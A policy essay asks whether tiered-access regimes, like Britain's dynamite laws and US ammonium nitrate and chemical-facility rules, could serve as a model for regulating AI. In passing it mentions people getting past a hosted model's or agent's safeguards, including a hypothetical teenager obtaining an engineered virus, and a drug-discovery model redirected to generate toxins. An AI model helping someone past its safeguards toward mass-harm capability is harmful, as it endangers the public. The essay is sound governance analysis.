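# Tiered public access to hazardous materials and tools as a model for AI

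## What tiered access is, and the argument from it to AI

Tiered access regulates a hazardous good by leaving most of it open to the public and tightening the conditions as the possible harm grows. For example, anyone can buy a household smoke detector containing a speck of radioactive americium, but a company needs a licence to buy a radioactive source strong enough to photograph the inside of a steel weld. Governments regulate fertilizer, pesticides, firearms, explosives and laboratory pathogens in similar ways. In the past few years, several writers have asked whether artificial intelligence could be regulated this way too, with nearly everyone free to use it and conditions only on the small part of its abilities that is dangerous.

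The danger at issue is mass-harm capability, the ability of one person or a small group to kill or injure many people or to disable essential systems. Many regulated goods hurt people through accidents or single crimes. The hard question about AI is whether a society can prevent the rarer, larger harms without taking a useful technology away from everyone else.

A regulator can set tiers of access by substance, concentration or quantity. Substance is the coarsest criterion. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, sorts chemicals into schedules by risk, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Concentration allows finer distinctions, so a shop may be allowed to sell a weak solution of a chemical but not a strong one. *Examples of Regulated Things* (Korzekwa and Heninger, 2023), a draft list for people thinking about rules on AI hardware, notes that many regulations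 apply only to someone who owns more than a certain amount. Above that amount, the owner may need a licence, or a prescription from somebody who has one.

Rules can also depend on who the buyer is (age, criminal record, profession) or on what the buyer wants the good for, so that a quarry can buy explosives but someone who is merely curious can't. Other rules only require a record of the sale, which doesn't prevent anyone from buying but gives the police a lead to investigate. Most real regimes combine several kinds of rule. Manufacturers sometimes build limits into the product as well. For example, some commercial drones have preset "geofences" that make them hover at a virtual boundary (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*). The closest equivalent in AI is a model's safeguards, the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with serious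 harm.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using a vast set of examples, and the weights and the user's input together determine the model's output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

Developers offer models in two main ways. One is to host the model, which stays on the provider's servers while people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Every request passes through the provider. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), this lets the provider watch for abuse, limit how fast anyone can use the model, cut off a user, update the safeguards and withdraw the model.

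An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them come without the training data or the training pipeline. It also stresses that a developer can release the weights of a hosted model later but cannot withdraw weights already released. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, explains that a website can take the file down, but anyone who already has it can share it by other means.

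People who are allowed to download a model may still be unable to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the strongest open-weight models, on one's own machines took at least eight specialized Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. A student with a phone could use a hosted rival for almost nothing. But people can rent the chips by the hour, and the paper also reports that small models distilled from a strong Chinese system ran on a personal computer. Openness and accessibility therefore overlap but differ, and a tiered regime has to deal with both.

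### What "democratizing AI" can mean

Companies on both sides of this divide say that they are democratizing AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings of the term. Democratizing use means making AI easy for many people to use. Democratizing development means letting more people help design and build it. Sharing weights is one way to do this, and others include grants of computing time, training courses and no-code tools. Democratizing profits means spreading the money, for example through taxes or a pledge by AI firms to give away part of any enormous windfall. Democratizing governance means spreading influence over decisions about AI's use, development and profits.

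These goals can conflict. If the public, properly consulted, wants an AI system restricted, democratic governance will narrow its use. Seger and colleagues don't see that as a defeat for democracy, and compare it to legal limits on certain medications, treaties on nuclear weapons and the regulation of hazardous laboratories. They also show that people can benefit from a tool without having access to it. Few people have any use for an AI system that searches for new drugs, and the same system can search for poisons. If only a small number of approved researchers could run it, everyone could still have the medicines.

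The comparison with hazardous goods is mainly about whether ordinary people can keep using capable AI for ordinary purposes while a narrow set of abilities is available only under certain conditions. It also concerns development, because some kinds of building require the model's weights. A hospital may want to run a model on records that must not leave the premises, a researcher may need to study a model's internals, and speakers of a small language may want to adapt a model to their language when its maker never will. Open-weight release also has powerful supporters, including a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft that urged policymakers in July 2026 to promote it (Fortune, 2026).

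### Guns, cars, dynamite

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, makes the comparison most bluntly. Americans may own guns, Smith observes, but not a tank with a working main gun, and certainly not a nuclear bomb. Smith's explanation is that a state has to keep its monopoly on force, so private weapons have a ceiling. (The tank example is slightly too strong. US federal law classes the gun as a "destructive device", which a private person can own after registration and approval where the state allows it. That makes it an even better example of a tier.)

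Smith contrasts guns with cars. A driver can kill a crowd, but the public may still own cars because controlling them like guns would wreck the economy. Smith sees AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks for a user, as resembling both guns and cars. They promise huge gains in productivity, but Smith expects them to become more dangerous than any gun. In the essay's worst case, an angry teenager gets past an agent's safeguards and uses the agent to obtain an engineered virus. Smith suspects that weapons law doesn't cover AI agents mainly because nobody has yet used one for an atrocity, much as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001.

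This is a good argument for worrying about the most dangerous systems. It is less help in deciding where to draw lines between tiers, because Smith treats agents more or less as a single category. *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, goes further in distinguishing between systems. It proposes that particular AI systems will resemble different products of industrial chemistry.

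Mustard gas stands for AI with no purpose except destruction. Chemists recognized what it could do in 1913, armies used it in 1917, and a treaty prohibited it in 1925. The writer recommends a similar agreement not to make or spread that kind of AI. Dynamite stands for tools that are equally good for digging tunnels and for assassinations. The writer advises keeping such tools widely available, above all to defenders, but warns about licensing. France required licences to make explosives, and the paperwork was unfinished when war with Prussia broke out in 1870, so the Prussians had dynamite and the French did not. Leaded gasoline stands for harm without malice. General Motors sold a fuel additive that poisoned people through normal use, and the remedy would have been to listen to the critics in 1925.

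Of dynamite, mustard gas and leaded gasoline, only dynamite calls for tiered access. A ban is enough for mustard gas, and checking the buyers of leaded gasoline would have achieved nothing, because ordinary driving caused the harm. It is unclear where the typology would place a general-purpose AI model, which can help with a school essay, a tunnel or a bomb. Toh and Jain try to resolve this with three tiers designed for AI. The bottom tier would contain deliberately limited models for learning, with open weights; the middle tier would be for research and development, with registration and usage controls that grow with capability; and the top tier would contain frontier systems that only vetted organizations could use and nobody could download. Each system would be scored on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and demonstrated safety, and the highest tier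 it reached on any of these four would apply. Toh and Jain argue for the scheme from principle, not from evidence of how tiers have worked elsewhere.

### The argument, premise by premise

Behind these comparisons lies an argument that its users seldom write out in full:

1. Tiered regimes keep ordinary access to hazardous goods wide.
2. They reduce mass harm at a cost that society can bear.
3. AI resembles these goods in the respects that make the regimes work.
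4. So wide access to AI and limits on its mass-harm capability can coexist.

The conclusion is a modest claim about what can be done, and it would still hold if every current arrangement for AI turned out to be a poor one. It could also be true even if the argument for it fails, since a society might manage both things by methods other than those used for fertilizer and guns.

The claim about wide access is probably the easiest to check, because one can look at who buys what and who gives up when the form gets longer. The claim about harm is much harder to check, because mass attacks are rare, so a decade without one proves little, and a regime can fail in ways that are hard to detect. One is diversion, the movement of a controlled good from lawful holders to people who are not entitled to it. Another is substitution, when a would-be attacker responds to a restriction on one means by turning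 to another. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects substitution in AI too, and argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative will shift demand to informal channels and foreign providers that nobody can audit.

To judge whether a restriction burdens honest users too much, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of honest use. The second, which they call targetedness, is the fraction of that harm the restriction prevents divided by the fraction of that value it destroys. If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the value it destroys.

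Suppose, for illustration, that one use in a million is a misuse, and that a filter blocks 90% of misuses and 1% of honest uses. Its targetedness is 90. If the average misuse does a thousand times as much harm as the average honest use does good, the harm ratio is 0.001 and the product is 0.09, so the filter blocks about eleven times as much good as it prevents harm. If the average misuse is instead a million times as harmful, the harm ratio is 1 and the product is 90, so the same filter prevents 90 times as much harm as it blocks good. Tiered access follows the same logic, since a check that would be absurd for a garden product can be worthwhile for something that could kill thousands. Nobody knows these numbers for AI with any precision, and whether a filter is worthwhile depends heavily on them.

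The argument depends most on the claim that AI resembles hazardous materials and tools, so the choice of comparison matters a great deal. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, looked at nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that none fits AI perfectly. Vermeer thinks a regime like the nuclear one might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can watch, while something closer to the rules for genetic engineering might suit AI that is dangerous and easy to get. Vermeer also found that things without physical form are far harder to govern, and that effective regimes have concentrated on physical assets. Model weights, unlike fertilizer, rifles and radioactive sources, are files with no physical form.

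### Three conditions

"Resembles in the respects that matter" is too vague to test. Three conditions make it more definite, and each can hold for one good and fail for another.

Separability is the degree to which one can separate the dangerous form of a good from the useful form. It is high when a weak solution is enough for household use and only a strong one is dangerous, and low when the same thing in the same amount serves both purposes. Precursors, chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also turn into explosives or illegal drugs, vary widely in separability. Anderljung and Hazell give a discouraging example for AI, in which two researchers redirected a drug-discovery program towards toxicity and it produced over 40,000 candidate toxins within hours. A question about how to break into a computer network is just as ambiguous, since it might come from a criminal or from someone whose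 job is to protect the network. When a regime can't separate the forms of a good, it has to separate the users, and so it relies more on the next condition.

A control point is a step that every user must pass through and where someone can check or refuse access. A gun dealer's counter is a control point for sales that go through dealers. Rules against money laundering depend on banks as control points, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that this approach is hard to copy for AI because some AI runs on its owners' own machines, with no intermediary. A hosted model has a control point as long as the provider keeps control of the weights.

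A regime has leak containment if one failure of control releases only a limited amount of harm. No regime stops every theft or catches every false name on a form. Regimes for physical goods can tolerate some failures because a stolen rifle is only one rifle and a stolen sack of fertilizer can be used only once. A user whose prompts defeat a hosted AI model's safeguards gets answers only until the provider notices and closes the gap, but a person who takes a copy of the weights keeps it and can make more copies at almost no cost. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish theirs regardless; they claim only that tiers would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive. The value of that depends on how much harm a single copy could do.

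## Licensing makers, sellers and stores: the dynamite laws

The Swedish chemist Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. Its active ingredient, nitroglycerine, was much more powerful than gunpowder, but a jolt could set it off. Nobel mixed it with an absorbent powder, and the result was stable enough to ship by the crate to mines, quarries and railway works. It was also cheap, and one person could carry enough of it in a bag to wreck part of a building.

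In *Power to the People*, the terrorism scholar Cronin argues that inventions available to ordinary people have long driven new kinds of political violence. The book's two main historical cases are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book with a reply from Cronin, summarizes how Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, lost control of it. He tried to keep control through patents and a network of factories, but competitors brought out their own mixtures, and as many as 125 varieties were eventually on sale. Armies found dynamite too unstable for artillery, so revolutionaries learned to use it in small bombs before soldiers did. Governments hesitated to restrict it, even after a run of accidents and attacks, because demand from railways and mines was so strong.

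Britain did restrict it fairly early, at first only to prevent accidents.

### The accident law

An 1866 act on the carriage of dangerous goods classed nitroglycerine as "specially dangerous", according to a summary of old statutes by Waltham Abbey Royal Gunpowder Mills. In July 1869, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, three MPs brought in a bill to ban imports of nitroglycerine for a limited period and to regulate its carriage. It became the Nitro-Glycerine Act 1869. In practice, the government controlled nitroglycerine through tiered licences. According to The Gazette, the official journal, a general licence covered certain nitroglycerine preparations on fixed conditions, and anyone who wanted to handle other quantities or preparations, or to import, export or manufacture them, needed a special licence.

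The *Explosives Act 1875* replaced this with a single system for gunpowder and every other explosive. It set these tiers for gunpowder:

| Who kept it | How much | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A private person, for their own use | Up to 30 lb | None |
| Registered premises, such as a shop | Up to 200 lb in a detached building or an outdoor safe, 50 lb loose in a house | Name and occupation on a local register, for a yearly fee of a shilling at most |
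| A licensed store, for a user such as a quarry | Up to two tons, depending on the building and its distance from others | A licence from the local authority |
| A factory or magazine (a large store) | Whatever the licence allowed | The Home Secretary's approval of a scale plan, then a local hearing open to objectors |

The same tiers applied to other explosives, with the amounts set by government order. Importing dynamite required a licence from the Home Secretary. The government could also ban outright any explosive it judged too dangerous. It appointed inspectors to enforce these rules, and police officers could read the local registers free of charge.

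Nearly all the conditions concerned buildings, quantities and handling. Factory workers had to wear clothes without pockets so they could not carry in matches. Dealers could not sell gunpowder in the street or to a child who looked under thirteen. But an adult buyer never had to explain what the powder was for, and a local authority had to license a store if the building and site met the rules. The penalties, like the conditions, were those of a safety code. Someone who hid 100 pounds of gunpowder in an unauthorized place could lose it and be fined £10.

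The Act probably worked as a safety code. Sir Richard Cross, who had been Home Secretary when Parliament passed it, told the Commons in 1883 that it had saved many lives in gunpowder factories and elsewhere. Cross was not a neutral judge and gave no figures, but the Liberal government, which was about to toughen the law, did not dispute his claim.

### The law against attackers

In the early 1880s Irish nationalists based in the United States, known as Fenians, carried out a bombing campaign in Britain. The 1875 Act was almost useless against them. In Hansard's *Commons Chamber* report for 9 April 1883, the Home Secretary, Sir William Harcourt, explained that Parliament had aimed the Act at careless people rather than criminals. Anyone could keep 15 pounds of dynamite at home, so a lodging house with ten tenants could lawfully contain 150 pounds. Someone with registered premises could keep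 60 pounds, and the local authority could not refuse registration, however unfit the applicant. Harcourt said a man then in custody in Birmingham for making nitroglycerine could demand registration on release. Even possession with intent to commit a serious crime carried only two years in prison.

Harcourt's bill created new crimes and left the licensing tiers unchanged. Causing a dangerous explosion would carry up to life imprisonment, even if nobody was hurt, and possessing explosives with intent to cause harm would carry up to twenty years. The most unusual clause became section 4 of the *Explosive Substances Act 1883*. It applied to anyone who made or knowingly possessed an explosive in circumstances that raised a "reasonable suspicion" of an unlawful purpose. Such a person was guilty unless they could show that the purpose was lawful, and faced up to fourteen years in prison. Harcourt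 defended the reversed burden of proof by comparing it to an 1861 law on people caught at night with housebreaking tools.

The bill also defined "explosive substance" to include the ingredients of explosives. Otherwise, Harcourt said, a suspect could keep them in separate rooms and defy the police until he mixed them.

This part drew the best criticism. In the Lords that evening, according to Hansard, the Conservative leader Lord Salisbury objected that the definition covered sulphuric acid, alcohol, sawdust and a silver compound that photographers used every day. He would have accepted a temporary measure but thought Parliament was making permanent criminal law in a panic. The Lord Chancellor replied that honest owners were protected because the circumstances had to be suspicious and the Attorney General had to approve every prosecution. He defended making the law permanent on the grounds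 that the substances would remain just as dangerous even if the conspiracy passed.

Both answers are reasonable, though the first leaves a photographer dependent on officials' good sense. An MP had already asked in the Commons whether a poor man suspected of poaching could go to prison over an ounce of gunpowder.

The bill passed through every stage in both Houses on 9 April. The Spectator's *News of the Week* remarked that the Commons had not seriously challenged it, although the bill compelled witnesses to incriminate themselves and put the burden of proof on the accused. The offence is still law (*Explosive Substances Act 1883, Section 4*).

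The government introduced buyer checks separately, through orders made under existing licensing powers. By late May 1883, anyone who wanted to keep dynamite, even for private use, needed a certificate from the police or magistrates stating that they were a proper person to have it. The certificate was free, and Harcourt insisted that a respectable person would have no trouble getting one. Miners needed one too. Harcourt said that mine owners generally stored the dynamite and handed it out for each day's work, and that he hoped all of them would, because it was extremely dangerous for miners to keep it at home.

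According to Hansard, the MP Joseph Cowen asked in the debate of 24 May whether there was any evidence that criminals had bought dynamite from dealers. Harcourt answered that under the old law the government didn't know how people got it, which was why it wanted a register. Cowen also suggested that sales had halved in some mining districts. Harcourt replied that nearly all the complaints came from manufacturers, not users, and saw no harm in the rules. Nobody in the exchange could say whether the missing sales would have gone to miners put off by the paperwork, to miners who had switched to gunpowder (which the new rule didn't cover), or to anyone dangerous.

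### Germany and the United States

Germany passed an explosives law on 9 June 1884, less than a year after anarchists tried to blow up the Kaiser at the unveiling of a monument. It combined in one statute controls that Britain had spread across several. The law required police permission to make, sell, import or possess explosives, and makers and dealers had to keep a register of how much they had, where it came from and where it went. It exempted explosives used mainly for shooting, so hunters were largely unaffected. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, lists similar laws against the criminal use of explosives in Austria in 1885 and Belgium in 1886.

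The United States took much longer. In May 1886 somebody threw a dynamite bomb at police who were breaking up a workers' rally in Haymarket Square, Chicago. Seven officers died, and Illinois hanged four anarchists without establishing who had thrown the bomb. Even after this, Congress left explosives to the states and cities until the Federal Explosives Act of 1917, which created federal licences for makers, sellers and users of explosives, but only while the country was at war.

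In September 1920 a bomb on Wall Street killed 38 people, but Congress did not create permanent federal licensing in response. It revived the wartime controls for the Second World War and dropped them again afterwards. Permanent federal licensing of makers, importers and dealers began with the Organized Crime Control Act of 1970, which followed another wave of bombings. People buying explosives in their own state still needed no federal permit until Congress changed the rule in 2002.

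Cronin describes governments as reluctant to burden a profitable industry, and this history fits that description well. The wartime acts show that federal licensing was workable half a century before Congress made it permanent.

### What the laws achieved

There is no good measurement of how many attacks the dynamite laws prevented. The closest starting point is Jensen's count of anarchist violence outside Russia, in which at least 160 people were killed and about 500 injured between 1880 and 1914. That is fewer than five deaths a year across all the countries concerned, and it includes shootings and stabbings.

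The timing of the bombings does not suggest that the laws worked. Several northern European countries passed explosives laws in the mid-1880s, but the 1890s were far more violent. By then, most of the bombing had moved to Spain, Italy and France. Strict laws could have pushed attackers there, but local politics could also explain the shift, and Belgium suffered bombings in the 1890s despite its 1886 law.

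Attackers could also get explosives without going to a licensed dealer. In France in early 1892, the anarchist Ravachol and several accomplices stole dynamite from a quarry near Paris, and bombs exploded the next month at the homes of a judge and a prosecutor. The man in Birmingham had been making his own nitroglycerine, so the 1883 Act had to cover ingredients too. Printed instructions were also available. The German-born anarchist Johann Most published a manual, *The Science of Revolutionary Warfare*, in 1885, and the judge at the Haymarket trial admitted it as evidence.

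Others used no explosives. According to Jensen, anarchists or former anarchists assassinated seven monarchs and heads of state or government between 1894 and 1912. The killers of President Carnot of France and Empress Elisabeth of Austria used blades, and those of King Umberto of Italy and President McKinley used revolvers. No dynamite law could have stopped these four killings, but the killers weren't necessarily substituting other weapons for dynamite, since a revolver may simply be the better weapon against one person.

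Jensen attributes the decline of anarchist violence before the First World War mainly to politics. Where workers could join strong unions, fewer of them thought bombing was worthwhile. By 1900 Britain had more than twice as many union members as Germany and four times as many as France, and it largely escaped anarchist terrorism. Governments that played down the threat did better than those that repressed whole movements, because heavy-handed repression made the violence worse. Jensen also credits careful police intelligence, especially the work of the Special Branch, a political police unit that Britain had set up against the Fenians. It prevented several anarchist bombings in the 1890s. Jensen gives some credit to the explosives law as part of the same British response, but doesn't try to separate its effect from that of the police.

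Cronin puts much more weight on the technology. The book's summary claims that dynamite and the Kalashnikov each spurred terrorist and insurgent movements "that killed millions". For anarchists' use of dynamite, that is very hard to reconcile with Jensen's figures. Even in Russia, where state authority partly collapsed after the 1905 revolution, terrorists of all kinds killed or wounded 17,000 people between 1901 and 1916, according to an estimate Jensen cites.

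Earlier and stricter controls might have prevented a good deal of violence if Cronin is right about the importance of availability, but less if Jensen is right. The geography supports Jensen's view, since dynamite was on sale throughout the industrial world while anarchist killings varied enormously from country to country. Cronin better explains why bombs became a weapon for small groups at all. A summary of another essay by Jensen, on the University of Stirling's *Bach Jensen* page, suggests a position between the two, with dynamite as one cause alongside ideology, repression and economic trouble.

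In *The Wrong Hands*, Ann Larabee, a professor of English, examines the American government's long effort to treat weapons manuals as criminal. Anderson (2016), in *The History of Do-It-Yourself Weapons and Explosives Manuals in America*, notes that the book is mostly about the fights over publishing and owning such manuals, not about how far bombers relied on them. The book therefore cannot settle whether Most's manual caused any deaths. It does show that a government that starts by controlling a substance may soon want to control what people read about it, which could threaten free speech. Cronin, who argues for more regulation, gives this risk less attention.

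### Judging the regime

Dynamite had low separability. The same stick could split rock or kill a crowd, and no weaker version would have been much use to a quarry. Avant makes a similar point about dangerous technologies in her review of Cronin's book, writing that the low price, portability and ease of use that attract attackers also make them useful. Quantity limits reduced the damage from accidental fires but did little against attackers, since 15 pounds was plenty for a bomb. The law therefore moved on to judging people and their purposes. The problem was worse for the ingredients, as Salisbury saw, because nearly everyone who owned them was harmless.

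The control points were reasonably good. Large-scale production of dynamite needed a factory, which inspectors could find, and imports came through ports. Control was weaker closer to the user, since a miner might keep a few sticks at home or a quarry might guard its store poorly. Harcourt hoped every mine would hand out each day's supply from its own store, which would have moved the control point closer to the moment of use. Home manufacture avoided all these checks, but it was dangerous and left traces, and in Birmingham the police stopped it before an attack.

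The arrangement was tolerable because leaks could be contained. Thieves who robbed a quarry got a fixed amount of dynamite, and once they had used it they had to steal again and risk arrest again. Police could recover what was left, and by the 1890s Britain and France had facilities for disposing of captured bombs. As a result, under a regime with weak buyer checks and a fourteen-year sentence for suspicious possession, the death toll outside Russia stayed in the hundreds despite frequent leaks and an enormous legal trade in explosives. Most's manual could not be contained in this way, because a reader could use it, keep it and let somebody else copy it.

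## Fertilizer controls in the United States after Oklahoma City

On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh, a former soldier who hated the federal government, set off a truck bomb outside a federal office building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. The bomb's main ingredient was ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that farmers bought by the ton. McVeigh's accomplice, Terry Nichols, had bought it from a farm cooperative in Kansas under a false name. Federal law did regulate commercial explosives, and prosecutors said the two men stole theirs from a quarry, as Ravachol had done a century earlier.

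Ammonium nitrate was too common to license like dynamite, which has a limited number of users, most of them companies with a site that an inspector can visit. Farms all over the country used ammonium nitrate, as did the makers of mining explosives. It is also used in first-aid cold packs, according to *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, a summary by CISA, the federal agency now responsible for chemical security. Some foreign governments banned it as a fertilizer, but Congress first asked for research.

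### Tracers, additives and watchful dealers

The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which became law a year after the bombing, put no limits on fertilizer sales, though it did require rules for the transfer of dangerous pathogens. It directed the Treasury to study whether manufacturers could mark explosives so that investigators could trace them, whether they could make common chemicals inert, and whether the government should control precursors.

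Making fertilizer inert was the most attractive idea because it would have separated farm use from bomb-making at the factory. If an additive left fertilizer good for crops but useless for bombs, anyone could go on buying it without a name check. In its 1998 report *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings*, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, said that no known additive did this reliably. It also advised against compulsory tracers for the time being. Tracers are coded particles that survive a blast and identify the product. They might help the police solve a bombing, but a tracer in bulk fertilizer could easily lead to a batch spread over hundreds of farms.

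The council recommended a modest form of tiered access. Shops would sell packaged fertilizer to the public only in blends that could not detonate, unless the buyer showed identification and the seller kept a record. Congress did not enact the recommendation.

In the meantime, ATF, the federal agency that polices explosives, and the fertilizer industry set up a voluntary program called "America's Security Begins With You", which encouraged dealers to know their customers. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2011) describes it as the chief voluntary effort to secure the supply chain.

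In 2002, the Safe Explosives Act extended the federal permit requirement to people buying explosives within their own state. ATF counts explosive mixtures containing ammonium nitrate as explosives, but not the fertilizer itself, so buyers needed a federal permit for the mixtures but not for their main ingredient. Harcourt had dealt with a similar gap in Britain in 1883 by extending the criminal law to cover ingredients.

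### The rule Congress ordered

In December 2007 Congress told DHS to regulate the sale of ammonium nitrate. The scheme, set out in the U.S. Code's *Secure Handling of Ammonium Nitrate* (2024), is much less strict than licensing. Buyers and sellers must register, and buyers must state how they intend to use the material. DHS checks each name against the government's terrorist watchlist and should normally answer within 72 hours. It may reject someone on the list but doesn't have to. Sellers must verify the buyer's identity, keep records for two years and report any theft or unexplained loss within a day. A dealer who refuses a suspicious customer in good faith is protected from lawsuits.

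Congress also told DHS to make sure the rules did not unduly burden farmers. It gave DHS six months to propose a rule and a year to finish it. But the ban on sales to unregistered buyers would start only six months after the final rule, so sales would continue unchanged for as long as DHS failed to finish.

DHS missed the first deadline and asked for comments in October 2008. It received 33 responses, 20 from companies and trade associations and only one from a farmer. All 15 respondents who discussed registration wanted it to be simple. Some thought an online form would be quick and cheap, but others said many users had no computer and would have to buy one or travel to register.

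The requirement to report losses was also awkward, because ammonium nitrate changes weight in transit as it spills from railcars and absorbs moisture. Commenters told DHS that a 90-ton shipment could easily lose 200 to 500 pounds on the way. An inspector trying to account for every pound would routinely find discrepancies, and a thief could hide a substantial amount among them.

The proposed rule came out in August 2011, more than three years late. It would have applied to sales of 25 pounds or more, and to mixtures that were at least 30% ammonium nitrate by weight. These thresholds would have exempted cold packs and small research samples.

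DHS put the cost at between $300 million and about $1 billion over ten years, with a central estimate of $671 million. About three quarters of that was for checks at the point of sale. Registration accounted for $71 million and the federal government's costs for $55 million, so dealers and their customers would have borne most of the cost.

DHS calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one attack the size of Oklahoma City every 14 years, but it did not estimate how many attacks the rule would prevent. The United States had suffered one such attack in the previous 16 years. On that record, the rule would have had to stop practically every attack of that size to break even, which is a demanding standard for a name check. The calculation is fragile, though, because a single larger attack would have made the rule look cheap, and the rule might also have prevented smaller ones.

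### Why it stalled

Nobody has fully explained what held up the rule. Daren Coppock, president of the Agricultural Retailers Association, the dealers' trade group, told Claims Journal (2013) that the industry was "firmly behind" the rule and had expected an incident without one. Opinion on the farm side was more divided. Commenters from some states said ammonium nitrate was the best source of nitrogen for certain crops, while others thought most growers could switch. Many commenters expected that regulating this fertilizer alone would raise its price and drive buyers away.

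Senator Bob Casey of Pennsylvania, who had worked to keep ammonium nitrate away from insurgents in Afghanistan, wanted the rule finished immediately. A DHS official replied that the department was trying to protect the public while minimizing the economic impact, according to Medill, a news service run by Northwestern University's journalism school. This is probably the closest thing to an explanation for the delay in the public record. The rule would impose definite costs on identifiable businesses to prevent an attack that might never have happened anyway. Congress had set deadlines but no penalty for missing them.

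By 2011 nearly all states regulated ammonium nitrate in some way, and many had rules on registration and sales records. But Medill reported that experts worried a criminal could buy it in a state without such rules.

DHS then commissioned a study of precursor controls from the National Academies, the Research Council's parent body. Released in late 2017 and dated 2018, *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* compared four approaches to sales to private individuals. The government could ban such sales of the most dangerous precursors, license the buyers, keep a register of purchases, or leave the law alone and expand voluntary measures.

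A ban would be the easiest for shops to apply but would hit hobbyists and other harmless users hardest. Licences would let some of them continue, but they would have to apply and a government office would have to process their applications. A register would turn away few people and would mostly help investigators. The Academies' committee did not choose between them, and told DHS to analyse the costs and benefits more rigorously first. It concluded that any strategy should cover several chemicals at once to limit substitution, which was a serious criticism of a rule that covered only ammonium nitrate.

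In June 2019 CISA published a redacted technical report by Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, on products containing ammonium nitrate, and took comments until September. No new proposal followed, although Congress had wanted a rule by the end of 2008. The Department of Homeland Security's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025), its list of pending rules, classed the program as a long-term action and listed the date of the next proposal as "To Be Determined". A budget document quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, then cited the delay as one reason for cutting the number of chemical security inspectors, who would enforce the rule.

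### Guarding the stockpiles

While the sales rule was pending, DHS ran another program for facilities that held dangerous chemicals in bulk. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) began in 2007 and covered more than 300 chemicals, including ammonium nitrate. Facilities had to report holding more than a set amount of any of these chemicals. DHS then decided which facilities were high-risk, and those had to meet 18 security standards and admit inspectors. CFATS put no conditions on who could buy the chemicals.

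This regime was tiered. According to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, about 45,000 American facilities handled hazardous chemicals in 2023. DHS had designated about 3,200 of them, or 7%, as high-risk. The rest did not have to meet the program's most expensive requirements.

The weakness of CFATS was that it relied on facilities to report themselves. On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, set off the ammonium nitrate stored there, and the explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The owner had told a Texas agency that the site held 270 tons, far above the CFATS reporting threshold, but had never reported it to DHS. DHS told Claims Journal that it did not investigate facilities that had filed nothing. The sales rule might have exposed the omission, since the depot would have had to register as a seller.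 CFATS was a security program and might not have prevented the fire even if DHS had known about the depot. But a regulator that relies on self-reporting needs another way to find those who don't report, and in this case the Texas agency already had the information.

CFATS ended on 28 July 2023, when its legal authority expired. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill two days before the deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky would not agree to a deal in time. The industry wanted the program back, and the Fertilizer Institute, a trade association, argued for reauthorization in RFD-TV's *Fertilizer Institute discusses why the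 CFATS program needs to be reauthorized*.

Congress had still not revived the chemical security program when GAO reported in September 2026. High-risk facilities now decide for themselves how much security they need. CISA told GAO that it could no longer identify such facilities or force them to fix a problem. CISA's chemical security staff also fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later.

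The companies and officials whom GAO interviewed most regretted losing CFATS's vetting of workers and visitors against the terrorist watchlist. Companies cannot do this themselves because the list is secret. CISA had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on it. The checks cost the agency about $500,000 a year for some eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, not counting what companies spent. That would be good value if even one of the 13 was planning an attack, but a place on the watchlist does not prove this, and nobody can count the people whom the checks deterred from applying. GAO recommended that CISA work out a voluntary version, but DHS refused, arguing that vetting without a regulatory framework would raise legal and practical problems.

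GAO also could not measure how well CFATS had worked as a whole, because CISA no longer kept the inspection data GAO requested in a form it could review. CISA officials recalled that inspectors had found faulty intrusion alarms, poor control of mislabelled chemicals and missing background checks. These findings suggest that facilities left to themselves overlook security problems, but they offer little evidence of how often an attacker would have exploited them.

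### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old Californian, Guy Edward Bartkus, blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him, injured several other people and wrecked the clinic. He believed that nobody should be born without their consent.

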